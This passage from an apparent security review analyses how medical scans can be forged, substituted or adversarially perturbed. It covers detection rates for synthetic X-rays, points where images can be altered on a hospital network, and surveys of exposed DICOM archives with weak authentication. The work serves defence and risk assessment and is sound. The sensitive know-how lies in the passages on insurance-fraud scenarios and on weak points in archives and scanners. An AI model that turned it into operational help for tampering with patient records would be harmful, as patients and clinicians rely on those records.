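Most recent work on editing lesions has a benign purpose, such as making training images of rare findings or checking what a model responds to, but the realism tests in these papers also indicate how good a forgery could be. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) describes software that removes nodules from CT scans to test how a lung cancer risk model reacts. Two radiologists looked at 40 small blocks of lung tissue, half real and half with a nodule removed, and were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They tended to call everything real. A reader with the whole scan might notice more, because a small block leaves out most of the chest.

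Seeing the whole lung did not help a radiologist identify added nodules in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026). The radiologist sorted 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules with 66% accuracy when each nodule was closely cropped, and with 56% accuracy when the whole lung was visible. In *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026), three radiologists also had difficulty identifying synthetic nodules on chest X-rays, labelling 80% of them as real, compared with 90% of the real nodules. One and three readers are too few to show how radiologists in general would do, but the results agree with CT-GAN's from 2019.

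A forger needs a tool that produces realistic images and also makes the requested change. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that adds disease to a real chest X-ray on request. A radiologist and a resident checked 800 of its images and found prominent disease other than the eight conditions under test in only 20. However, requested nodules appeared in only 70% of cases and emphysema in 76%, and the two readers did not agree consistently. A forger could look at the result and try again, which would be harder for malware working unattended on a hospital network.

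### Wholly synthetic radiographs

Image generators can also make an entire X-ray from a written description. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries on two sets of radiographs, 264 in total, half of them synthetic. The first set had 154 images of various body parts, and ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made the fakes. The second had 110 chest X-rays, and the fakes came from RoentGen, a model built for that purpose.

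The radiologists rated the image quality of the first set and gave diagnoses without knowing what the study was about. Seven of the 17 (41%) remarked without prompting that some images looked AI-generated. Once they knew the study's purpose, they sorted real from synthetic images with a mean accuracy of 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. Years of experience made no difference here either.

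Some news reports misread the 41%. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, for example, states that radiologists correctly identified fake images only 41% of the time when unaware that the set contained any. The figure is actually the share of radiologists who noticed that synthetic images were present at all. The blinded phase did not ask anyone to sort the images, so a radiologist counted in the 41% might have recognised most of the fakes or only a few. For the informed phase, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated radiographs escaped detection.

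The fakes were also medically convincing. Diagnostic accuracy was around 92% for both real and synthetic images, according to a summary by JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, so radiologists could identify the requested fractures and diseases in the fakes. The fakes were recognizable mostly by features that looked too neat, such as overly smooth bones, very symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often crossed only one side of the bone.

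A convincing synthetic radiograph shows that a generator can imitate the general look of an X-ray and a disease. That may be enough to deceive someone who has nothing to compare it with, such as an insurer assessing a claimed fracture. It doesn't show that the generator can alter a particular patient's scan without changing the rest of the anatomy. An X-ray generated from text won't match the patient's own ribs, heart outline and old injuries. A flat radiograph also doesn't show that the same tool could produce hundreds of consistent CT slices. Tordjman called synthetic CT and MRI the next step.

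Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested a method closer to editing a real scan. They used two newer general-purpose image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to make two versions of each diseased chest X-ray. For one version, the model worked from a text description alone. For the other, it also received a normal X-ray of a real person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the text-only images as synthetic but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic.

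Fakes made from a real image were harder to recognise, presumably because the model had less anatomy to generate. Studies of wholly synthetic images may therefore overestimate how often radiologists would spot an edited scan. However, 80% of the images were synthetic and the readers knew which disease each one was supposed to show, and these unusual conditions could have skewed the result in either direction. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the images showed the disease accurately, or whether the person in the starting image was still recognisable in the result.

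The fakes were easier to pick out when shown beside a real X-ray of the same disease. Readers who had missed a fake on its own then identified it 79% of the time if OpenAI's model had made it and 84% if Google's had. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the readers knew that one image in each pair was fake, which a radiologist in a hospital would not know.

### Substituting a genuine scan

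An attacker can substitute a scan without machine learning by finding a genuine one that shows the disease they want to fake, or lacks the one they want to hide, and filing it under the victim's name. Every pixel came from a real scanner, so the airways, blood vessels and noise are consistent with one another, and a reader looking for signs of AI will find none. However, the scan comes from another person or another day, and that mismatch can expose the substitution.

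Hospitals also file scans under the wrong patient by accident. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, cite a misfiling rate of 0.075% for radiography at one hospital. Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*, cite a much lower rate of 67 known wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million examinations at a large academic institution, but they describe it as a lower bound, and it excludes errors that nobody noticed.

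Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to recognise a completely replaced image, because the patient's history and earlier images would promptly alert them. However, readers missed most simulated accidental swaps in three experiments summarised by Tridandapani and colleagues, catching 0%, 12.5% and 31% of the wrong-patient errors from the radiographs alone. When they also had a photograph of the patient, taken along with the X-ray, they caught 94.4%, 64% and 77%. Three of the authors are affiliated with a company, Camerad Technologies, and disclosed relevant relationships, but the low rates without photographs matter more here.

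Emory University Hospital in Atlanta fitted cameras to its portable X-ray machines to photograph patients. In one case, a trainee radiologist compared a woman's abdominal X-ray with one from six days earlier and saw from the photographs that they showed different women. The earlier X-ray was of another patient, who had a gastric band, and the radiologist who read it had not looked at the photograph. Staff eventually identified the other woman from the background of her photograph. Photographs are better at catching accidents than attacks, though, because they are stored in the same archive as the X-rays, and someone who can replace one may be able to replace the other.

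The patient's own anatomy is harder to fake. Bones, organ shapes, implants and surgical scars persist between scans, and a gallbladder missing from one scan should not appear in a later one. According to *X-ray Recognition* (2023), changes in health and other factors make it hard to tell by eye whether two chest X-rays show the same person. Software does much better, and a model in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) judged whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient with 95.55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.9940.

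Ueda and Morishita built a similar system to catch misfiled images. It converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that characterises the person, then measures how similar two X-rays' lists are, so it can handle new patients without retraining. On a public dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.9894. At one threshold, it wrongly rejected 2.69% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted the same share of mismatched ones.

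Even that error rate would produce many false alarms in a hospital. Suppose 75 of 100,000 follow-up X-rays belong to the wrong patient. At that setting, the system would catch about 73 of them and also raise about 2,700 false alarms, or about 37 for every error it caught. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more swaps. Ueda and Morishita wrote in 2023 that no such method was yet in clinical use. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* extends the approach to trunk CT scans from different manufacturers' machines.

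An identity check would pass a CT-GAN forgery, because nearly all of the anatomy is still the patient's own, and it would also pass an old scan of the same patient with a new date. To detect the old scan, the hospital can search its archive for duplicates. Two scans taken on different days never match pixel for pixel, because position, breathing and noise vary, so an exact match means that someone has reused a file. If the copy has been cropped or saved again, a search for similar images may still find it. The 2021 re-identification study describes such a search, which ranks stored X-rays by their resemblance to a given one, but presents it as a privacy risk because outsiders could use it to expose patients' identities. Neither check is much use when someone replaces a first-time patient's scan with one from outside the archive, because the hospital has no earlier scan of that patient and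 no duplicate to find.

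## Why upstream tampering differs from an attack on the model's inputs

In machine learning, an input is whatever a trained model receives at inference, so altering a scan before it reaches a classifier is an attack on the classifier's inputs, even if someone does it in the archive days earlier. Researchers often define attacks this broadly. Mirsky and colleagues call CT-GAN an adversarial machine learning attack, although radiologists can see the nodules it adds. Chang and colleagues put invisible perturbations in the same category as *Jekyll*, the forgery software of Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021). Bortsova and colleagues define an adversarial attack more narrowly, as one that changes the network's prediction while preserving what the image shows.

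The broad usage mixes up where someone alters the image with how the alteration works. The two vary independently, as the examples in this grid show.

| Where the change happens | Perturbation | Forgery | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before capture | An adversarial patch on the camera lens | A mark painted on the skin to look like a melanoma | Another person poses as the patient |
| In the shared copy | A faint pattern added to the archived CT, with the nodule still in view | A nodule added to or removed from the archived CT | Another patient's CT filed under the victim's name |
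| In the model's copy | The same kind of pattern added on the classifier's server | A nodule removed on the classifier's server, while the radiologist's scan stays intact | Another patient's prepared scan given to the classifier |

Everything in the first two rows is upstream tampering, because the change comes before the preparation software makes the model's copy. The last row is an input attack, whatever the method. A file that a clinic submits to an insurer's classifier is harder to categorize, since the clinic alters it before the insurer's system prepares it. It counts as an input attack if the clinic crafted it to fool the model, but as upstream tampering if it is a forgery or another patient's scan, because it would then mislead anyone who looked at it.

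Changes before capture are easy to overlook. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who fixes an adversarial patch to a camera lens so that a third party's software classifies every retina as diseased. Because the patch is already in the image when the camera records it, checking that the file has not changed since capture would not reveal the tampering.

### Why an attacker who can rewrite the scan seldom needs a perturbation

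The case for treating the two classes separately rests on a short argument:

1. Anyone who can write a perturbation into the shared copy can write other pixel values there too, including a forgery or another patient's scan.
2. A forged or substituted scan can mislead the radiologist as well as the classifier, whereas a perturbation leaves the true evidence in front of the radiologist.
3. A forger needs no knowledge of the classifier. An attacker who wants a reliable perturbation needs the model's parameters or a good surrogate.
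4. An attacker with access to the shared copy therefore seldom has a reason to choose a perturbation.

Mangaokar and colleagues give much the same reasons for building their software. The attacker in their threat model can't send trial images to the classifier and doesn't know whether a person, a program or both will read the altered image.

CT-GAN showed that a forged CT scan can mislead both human and software readers. *Jekyll* extends the evidence to chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Its software learns from two collections of images, one healthy and one diseased, from different patients. During training, one network adds the disease to a healthy image and a second network converts the result back to a healthy one. Training penalizes any difference between this restored image and the original, which limits changes to the rest of the anatomy. Once trained, the software can redraw a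 single image of the victim with the disease added.

A separate classifier found the intended disease in 82.8% of the X-rays forged to show an enlarged heart, 95.7% of those forged to show fluid around the lungs, and all of the retinas forged to show advanced diabetic damage. Three doctors looked at 150 X-rays without knowing that 50 were forgeries. A majority saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the forgeries and 88% of the real cases. When the team asked them to tell real images from fake ones, they were right 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The doctors were residents in general or internal medicine, not radiologists, and every diseased image they saw, real or fake, was one a classifier had already rated as a clear case.

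A forger doesn't need to know anything about the model, but without that knowledge can't be sure how the classifier will answer. Some of the forged X-rays that failed to fool the classifier did show an enlarged heart, but not one large enough for the classifier to report. White-box perturbations defeated every classifier in the 2018 experiments, so an attacker who has the model's parameters and cares only about the classifier's answer might prefer to use one.

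Bortsova and colleagues object to an earlier step in the argument. They argue that even with the same access to a file, an attacker needs more skill to make a realistic forgery than a perturbation. A forger may struggle to control which structures change, and may need a large set of training images. They write that noise below a fixed limit, by contrast, is guaranteed to look realistic. They conclude that perturbations are a more feasible attack on medical systems, and therefore a more likely one.

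This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because newer software edits lesions so well. Even in 2019, CT-GAN needed only public scans. Bortsova's own evidence also casts doubt on the guarantee of realism, since the perturbations were already faintly visible on chest X-rays at the strength the team chose. The objection still has force for types of scan that have no forgery tool, though an attacker could substitute a genuine scan in those cases.

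### Gilmer's five kinds of attacker freedom

Researchers have the same dispute about machine-learning security in general. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized researchers for defending models against tiny perturbations without asking whether real attackers would limit themselves to those. They distinguished five levels of freedom an attacker may have in choosing what to present to a model. The medical examples in the last column are not theirs.

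| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may present | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Possible medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found convincing | A scan that a reviewer will compare by eye with the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, altered to evade a copyright filter | A patient's own X-ray, which must still match earlier ones |
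| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets past face recognition while guards watch | Any believable fracture, sent to an insurer with no earlier images |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, which has to deliver its advertisement | Any genuine melanoma that a rival's classifier will miss, to discredit the product |
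| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Any picture, sent to a classifier whose inputs nobody sees |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They accept that a less noticeable change often helps the attacker, because it makes the attack easier to deny or lets it run longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one, or by starting from a different image.

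They illustrate this with driverless cars. Someone with enough expertise can compute an alteration to a stop sign that makes a car's software misread it, but a vandal can knock the sign over, which works against any software. Their discussion of bank cheques is closer to radiology, with the teller in the radiologist's role. An attacker could craft a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum than the one written on it, but a teller who examined the cheque would see the mismatch, so traditional forgery may be more appealing.

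An attacker can also leave the image unaltered and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer's group calls the test set attack. The skin classifier in the 2018 medical experiments was wrong on 12.4% of unaltered images. A dishonest clinic that didn't care which patients it billed for could profit from some of those errors.

### The reply from medical fraud

Medical cases are better candidates for the missing example than stop signs are. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if its classifier confirms the diagnosis, and a dishonest dermatologist who perturbs the photographs to get that confirmation. Several features of this setting favour a perturbation.

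An insurer that checks identity by comparing each photograph with the patient's earlier ones, or that searches for reused images, could catch a substitution, but a perturbation would pass both checks.

A careful forgery may also pass an identity check. The *Jekyll* experiments tested only images that an identity classifier had recognised before the forgery. The classifier still assigned the forged image to the right patient in 95.2% of cases for an enlarged heart, 94.4% for fluid around the lungs and 88.4% for diabetic eye damage. With a simpler image translator, trained without any term for preserving identity, the rate was at most 0.3%. The identity check therefore gives an attacker a good reason to prefer a perturbation to a substitution, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a forgery.

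A perturbation can also pass human inspection, depending on what the inspector is looking for. Someone checking whether the photograph is genuine will see the right patient and no false anatomy. An inspector who diagnoses the image afresh will disagree with the classifier, but the disagreement looks like an ordinary model error, so the dermatologist can plausibly deny tampering.

A second diagnosis settles little in borderline cases, because specialists disagree about them. Finlayson and colleagues think that if a fraudster perturbed only these images, human reviewers would find the changes nearly impossible to detect. This is their most persuasive argument, because the classifier's false answer is one an honest doctor might have given, and the image contains nothing a reviewer could call fake. A forger could instead edit the image to exaggerate a doubtful mole, but anyone who later examined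 the patient's skin might notice the difference.

Finally, a clinic may be allowed to send images to an insurer's classifier but have no other access to the server. It then can't change the classifier's answer directly and can only alter the images it sends. This explains why the clinic would attack through an image, but not why it would choose a perturbation, since it controls every pixel it submits and could forge the whole image instead. That choice depends on the identity checks, the inspection and the doubtful diagnosis.

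These cases give an attacker good reasons to be subtle, but they don't quite supply the example that Gilmer's group was looking for. The dermatologist needs an image that is recognisably the patient's and looks untouched, and a content-preserving change is enough for that. The change would have to be indistinguishable only if a reviewer compared the image with the original, and a reviewer with the original file could also detect changes too small to see by subtracting one image from the other. The scenarios were also hypothetical, because they assumed that insurers and regulators would come to rely on classifiers.

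Later medical papers mostly restate the motive. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues published *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* in *Science* in 2019, and *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* names insurance fraud as a risk for classifiers that detect COVID-19 on CT.

Outside medicine, later work has tended to support Gilmer's doubts. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it was still unclear how the standard threat model of small perturbations applies to vision systems in use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It finds that some would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goals, and that some were demonstrations by academics that nobody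 had an obvious motive to repeat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients to craft an attack.

These findings carry over to medicine only in part. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, gives one reason for doubt, which is that outsiders aren't meant to query such systems. But outsiders can query a medical classifier that accepts images from clinics or patients. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence here, because a successful perturbation of a borderline image would probably pass for an ordinary mistake.

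### How the two classes compare

The table compares the usual form of upstream tampering, a forgery in the shared copy, with the usual form of an input attack, a perturbation of the model's copy or of a submitted image.

| | Forgery in the shared copy | Perturbation of the model's copy or a submission |
|---|---|---|
| Who is deceived | The radiologist, the classifier and the doctor who reads the report | The classifier, and anyone who relies on its answer without looking |
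| Access needed | The scanner, its network connection or the archive | The preparation software or classifier's server, or the right to submit images |
| Knowledge of the model | None | Its parameters, or a surrogate that resembles it |
| Persistence | Stays in the patient's record | Ends when the server deletes the file, though the wrong result remains |
| Later comparisons | May conflict with earlier or later scans | The hospital's own scans still agree with one another |
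| Traces | Editing flaws, and a stored file that differs from what the scanner made | A result that doesn't fit the scan, and a prepared copy that can't be reproduced |
| Main remedy | Proof that the scan hasn't changed since capture | A more robust model, a repeat run from the shared copy, or a human reading |

A tampered image stays in the patient's record, which helps the attacker at first because everyone who opens the record sees the same false evidence, so their readings don't contradict each other. This becomes a problem for the attacker when the patient is scanned again. Unless the attacker alters the new scan too, a nodule that was added will be missing from it, and a nodule that was removed will appear to be new.

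Mangaokar and colleagues planned for repeat visits by making one version of their software for severe diabetic eye disease and another for the more advanced proliferative stage, so that a forger could show the disease getting worse. For enlarged hearts, they had no images sorted by stage, so they blended the healthy and forged X-rays in different proportions, and a doctor confirmed that the intermediate images were plausible. An attacker using this method would still have to intercept every later scan, but some attackers wouldn't need to. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an injected tumour may achieve its purpose by frightening the patient, even if nobody treats it. For example, a candidate who withdraws from an election because of a forged scan probably won't re-enter it when a follow-up scan comes back clear.

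Forgeries can also leave small flaws. Many of the X-rays that *Jekyll* altered had a watermark in one corner, which the software reproduced slightly blurred. The team sharpened these marks before showing the images to doctors, so that the doctors would judge only the anatomy. A perturbation usually leaves no such visible flaw, but it makes the classifier's answer conflict with the scan, and a careful radiologist can notice that.

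The remedies differ because a classifier that reports a forged nodule has read its input correctly. Developers can train a model to resist perturbations, but this does not protect against forgery, since a convincing forged scan would mislead even a perfect classifier. The hospital instead needs evidence about the file's history. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of each image as soon as they capture it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any value in the file almost certainly changes the code.

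The hospital can't use a hash from the scanner to verify the model's copy in the same way, because the preparation software legitimately changes the values, so the hashes would never match. It can instead check that copy by preparing the intact scan again and comparing the results.

### What preparation does to a perturbation placed upstream

Researchers usually add a perturbation to an image that is ready for the model. Bortsova and colleagues explicitly assume in their threat model that the altered image goes directly into the network. A perturbation in the shared copy has to pass through the preparation software first.

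CT scanners record tissue in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Suppose the software keeps a window of 1,500 units, from −1,000 to 500, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A tissue value $h$ inside the window then becomes

$$v = \frac{h + 1000}{1500}$$

To change the model's value $v$ by 0.02, the attacker has to change the stored scan by 0.02 × 1,500 = 30 Hounsfield units. If the radiologist views the lungs with the same 1,500-unit window, that is about five of the 255 steps between black and white and may pass for noise. But radiologists also view the chest with a narrower window to see soft tissue. In a 400-unit window, the same change covers about 19 steps, so a pattern that goes unnoticed in the lung view could show up as graininess.

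Trimming removes part of the perturbation. For example, dense bone at 800 units lies above the window, so the software sets it to 1 whether or not the attacker has raised the original value to 830.

Resampling could do more damage to a perturbation. The sign of a perturbation often changes from one pixel to the next, so software that averages neighbouring pixels partly cancels it. If one pixel goes up by 30 units and its neighbour goes down by 30, their average stays the same. If the software averages four pixels that have each changed by 30 units with random signs, the typical remaining change is 15 units, or 0.01 on the model's scale. Broader patterns, in which neighbouring pixels change together, survive better.

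Rounding is a smaller obstacle. If the archive stores whole Hounsfield units, rounding shifts each value by at most half a unit, or about 0.0003 on the model's scale. That would erase a very faint perturbation but barely affect one of 0.02.

An attacker who knows the preparation steps can include them in the calculation and look for a pattern that still works afterwards. Preparation is therefore not a dependable defence, but it does require the attacker to know more. A forger can mostly ignore preparation. A solid nodule is roughly 900 units denser than the air-filled lung around it, about thirty times the change in the example, and a 10 mm nodule covers many pixels. Resampling blurs its edge slightly but doesn't remove it.

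### Two hard cases

Suppose someone stores a perturbed scan in the archive. The perturbation targets a model, as in an input attack, but everyone uses the altered file. This is best called upstream tampering by means of a perturbation. The altered file stays in the record, other software receives it, and the hospital may later use it for training. A hash stored at capture would expose the change, even if it is invisible.

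The attacker still needs to know something about the model, and the radiologist can still see the nodule. In a hospital, the main effect might be a delay if the classifier fails to move an urgent patient up the worklist. An attacker who wanted the disease to go unreported would do better to remove the nodule from the image.

Now suppose someone removes the nodule only from the model's copy. The altered image could deceive a radiologist, but no radiologist will open it. This is an input attack by forgery. As with a forgery in the archive, the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, and training the classifier to resist perturbations wouldn't help. In the hospital, the radiologist reads the intact scan and can overrule the classifier, but in the unattended setting the false result stands and the patient goes home, just as if someone had forged the archived scan. The intact scan still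 exists, though, so anyone who opens it later can find the nodule.

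## Places where a scan can be altered between patient and classifier

An attacker could alter a scan at seven points, from the patient's body to the software that feeds the classifier. The access required and the number of scans an attacker could alter vary a lot between these points.

| Point on the path | Access needed | Scans within reach | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body or lens, before capture | A moment with the patient or the camera | One patient, or every photograph taken through the lens | The shared copy, from the start |
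| Scanner and its workstation | Control of the workstation or of the appointment list | Everything that machine produces | The shared copy |
| Network link | A position on the link, and traffic that can be altered | Whatever crosses that link | The shared copy, or one of several transmissions |
| Archive | An account, a software flaw, or a server that accepts files from strangers | Every stored scan, including old ones | The shared copy |
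| Disc or another hospital's scan | Possession of the disc, or control of the sending system | One patient, or everything a linked hospital sends | The shared copy, once imported |
| Viewing workstation | Control of one reader's computer | The scans that reader opens | Usually only the picture on that screen |
| Gateway and preparation software | Control of the gateway or the classifier's server | Every scan sent to the classifier | The model's copy |

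### Before capture

The first opportunity to tamper comes before the image is taken and requires no access to a computer. A person can paint a mark on the skin, send somebody else to the appointment, or stick an adversarial patch on the lens of a retinal camera. The patch affects every photograph until someone removes it.

The medical evidence for a lens patch is indirect, because Finlayson and colleagues added their patches to image files rather than to a camera. A patch on a real lens would be too close to be in focus, so its fine detail would blur, and the lighting would change its colours. An attacker could try to compute a pattern that still works despite these changes. The patch would also push every patient's result towards the same answer. That might suit a clinic that wants to bill for as many diseased retinas as possible, but a screening programme would probably notice if nearly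 everyone tested positive.

CT and MRI scanners have no lens to tamper with, and a foreign object in the scanner would show up as one in the image. The simplest way to tamper with these scans before capture is to scan another person under the patient's name.

### The scanner and its workstation

A CT scanner's workstation, typically a Windows PC, controls the scan and sends the images to the archive. An attacker who controlled its software could alter the slices before any other system received them, so the archive, the radiologist and the classifier would all receive the altered version. Some scanners keep the raw measurements for a while, and a technologist who suspected tampering before they were deleted might be able to rebuild the true images.

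Most of the evidence here concerns known software flaws. Mirsky and colleagues cite US government warnings from 2018 about a line of Philips CT scanners with weak login checks and passwords built permanently into the software. They add that scanners rarely receive software updates, so such flaws can last for years. *Panoramic Corporation Digital Imaging Software* (2025), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a flaw that could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. An attacker could presumably then alter any image stored there, but would first need an account on the machine or some other way to run a program on it.

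An attacker can falsify the patient's details instead of the pixels. An administrative assistant usually maintains the technologist's patient list from a PC that also receives email. An attacker who controlled that PC could get a genuine scan filed under the wrong name.

Hospital systems exchange orders, patient details and results as text messages in a standard called HL7. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, found 917 HL7 services on the public internet in October 2025. Only 14 gave any sign of checking who had sent a message. The researchers assume that outsiders could alter data on almost all of the services, but they didn't test this and sent only a harmless query about a made-up patient.

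### The network link

The best evidence that the network link is vulnerable comes from a penetration test, in which Mirsky and colleagues looked for weaknesses in a working hospital's security with its full permission. They placed a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the network that leads to the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the device intercepted the scan.

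The workstation had sent the scan twice, once unencrypted to an internal web service for viewing images and once to the archive over TLS, the usual protocol for protecting network connections. To their surprise, the researchers could read the TLS transmission too. Within ten minutes they had also obtained the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members from other unencrypted traffic. An intruder could have used these credentials to move further into the network.

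An attacker who can read traffic cannot necessarily alter it undetected, because TLS can run in modes that leave the data unencrypted but still detect any change to it. The account of the test doesn't explain why the contents were readable. If the hospital's system was using such a mode, the device could have read the scan on its way to the archive but could not have changed it unnoticed. The transmission to the web viewing service had no such protection. An attacker who altered only that transmission would mislead doctors who used the web viewer, while the archive would still hold the true scan.

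The paper's abstract states that the team "intercepted and manipulated CT scans", but the detailed description of the test reports only an interception. No altered scan of a real patient entered the archive or reached a doctor. The test showed that an outsider could very quickly get into position to try to alter scans. It did not establish whether the archive would have accepted a forged file, whether the forgery would have been ready before a radiologist opened the scan, or whether staff would have found the device if it had stayed in place.

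Mirsky and colleagues count the wiring between scanners and archive among the points that expose every scan, though this is true only of a cable that all the scanners share. A device beside one scanner gets only that scanner's output. They also asked around and found that hospitals do not commonly encrypt imaging traffic on their internal networks. Old equipment often can't handle encryption, and some hospitals wrongly assume that an archive with no direct internet connection doesn't need it. A more defensible reason, mentioned by Brüggemann and colleagues, is that an expired security certificate can cut off communication between medical devices at a bad moment.

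### The archive, as seen from the internet

The archive gives an attacker the most material because it holds old scans as well as new ones. Most of the recent evidence on access to archives comes from researchers who search the internet for services that respond to the DICOM protocol. Such a service may be a hospital's archive, but it may also be a viewing program on a single PC, a research server or a fake.

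*A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by Huq and Alves, reports an analysis by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. In November and December 2025, they identified 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries. They used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and did not investigate the servers directly. Only five servers used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM, and 99.56% accepted a connection addressed to a default name. Huq and Alves found no scanners exposed to the internet, and only inferred that scanners were connected to the servers.

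In *Your MRI is Online* (2026), which covers only the United Kingdom, the security company Rapid7 found more than 30 healthcare systems that responded to DICOM requests and more than 15 archive devices reachable from the internet, some through ordinary web ports. Rapid7 checked only that the services responded, and says this doesn't necessarily imply full access to the archives behind them.

The other two studies tested more than whether a service responded. Brüggemann and colleagues asked each DICOM service for the first patient record it held, but looked only at the returned status code to avoid seeing anyone's data. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, tried to separate real services from decoys, fake servers that researchers set up to watch attackers. They connected without credentials and sent a harmless test command, but chose not to ask for patient data.

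| Source | Scans made | Services that responded | What further tests showed | Writing tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | 9,141 | 4,562 accepted a connection; 1,780 gave access to patient data | No |
| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | 3,627 | No direct tests | No |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026, repeated in April and May | 6,646, of which 4,021 seemed genuine | 3,979 accepted a connection and a test command without credentials | No |
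| Rapid7 | Published March 2026 | More than 30, UK only | No further tests | No |

The totals differ partly because the researchers checked different ports and counted different things. Brüggemann's group counted each combination of address and port, so one machine could appear more than once. For the UK, their scan found 133 machines, TrendAI's data showed 75, and Rapid7 reported more than 30.

Decoys also inflate the counts. Yaben and colleagues removed 2,625 of their 6,646 apparent services, or 39%. They discarded 1,419 machines that responded on at least four of the five ports tested, which real imaging systems seldom do. They discarded another 1,194 whose responses lacked an identifier that the DICOM standard requires and that every viewer they tested supplied. They treat the missing identifier as a rule of thumb, since other software might omit it too.

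By the same rule, TrendAI's total of 3,627 servers looks too high. Huq and Alves screened for decoys, but 1,175 of those servers returned no such identifier. Excluding them would leave about 2,450.

Yaben's group linked only five of the services' addresses to hospitals, and others to several clinics. According to HIPAA Journal, 231 of the 334 organisations that TrendAI could identify were in healthcare. About half of the services that Yaben's group found in January were unreachable by April, apparently because many were temporary or had changed address.

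### Reachable, readable and writable

A service is reachable if it responds to a connection from outside. It is readable if it then gives the outsider patient records or images. It is writable if it accepts an image from the outsider, or lets the outsider replace or delete one. An outsider needs write access to tamper with a scan.

DICOM has separate commands for testing a connection, searching, retrieving and storing, and a server can allow some and refuse others. For example, a viewing workstation may accept images from anywhere but have no searchable archive, while a server that shares images with outside doctors may allow searches but refuse new files. The standard makes user authentication optional. Many servers instead check that the caller addresses them by the right name, a short label that travels unencrypted and sometimes appears in software manuals. In the October 2025 scan, 3,355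 services refused a connection because the name was wrong, so even this weak check stopped many casual visitors.

Of the 9,141 reachable services that Brüggemann's group found, about one in five gave access to patient data. Some of those may have been decoys, which are usually built to return fake records. After the group reported the problems, 26 people answered its questionnaire, and 13 of them volunteered that their system was a decoy.

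None of the four studies tested whether a service was writable, which would have been unsafe because a test image stored in a live archive could end up in a patient's record. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory test in which Yaben and colleagues installed four archive servers and two viewers on their own machine with the firewall turned off. None of the products required users to authenticate, and any program that completed the opening handshake could use every DICOM command, including the one that stores images. Two products had somewhat safer defaults. One accepted connections only from the same computer, and the other checked the caller's name and network address. Many of the 3,979 open services would therefore probably accept an image from a stranger, but nobody has measured how many.

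An attacker who can add a new image to the archive can't necessarily change an existing one. If a file arrives with the same identifier as one already in the archive, the software may reject it, keep both or overwrite the original, depending on its settings. A forged scan stored beside the genuine one might confuse a radiologist, but it wouldn't replace the original. The forger would also have to match the patient's identity and the imaging order, or staff might never open the file.

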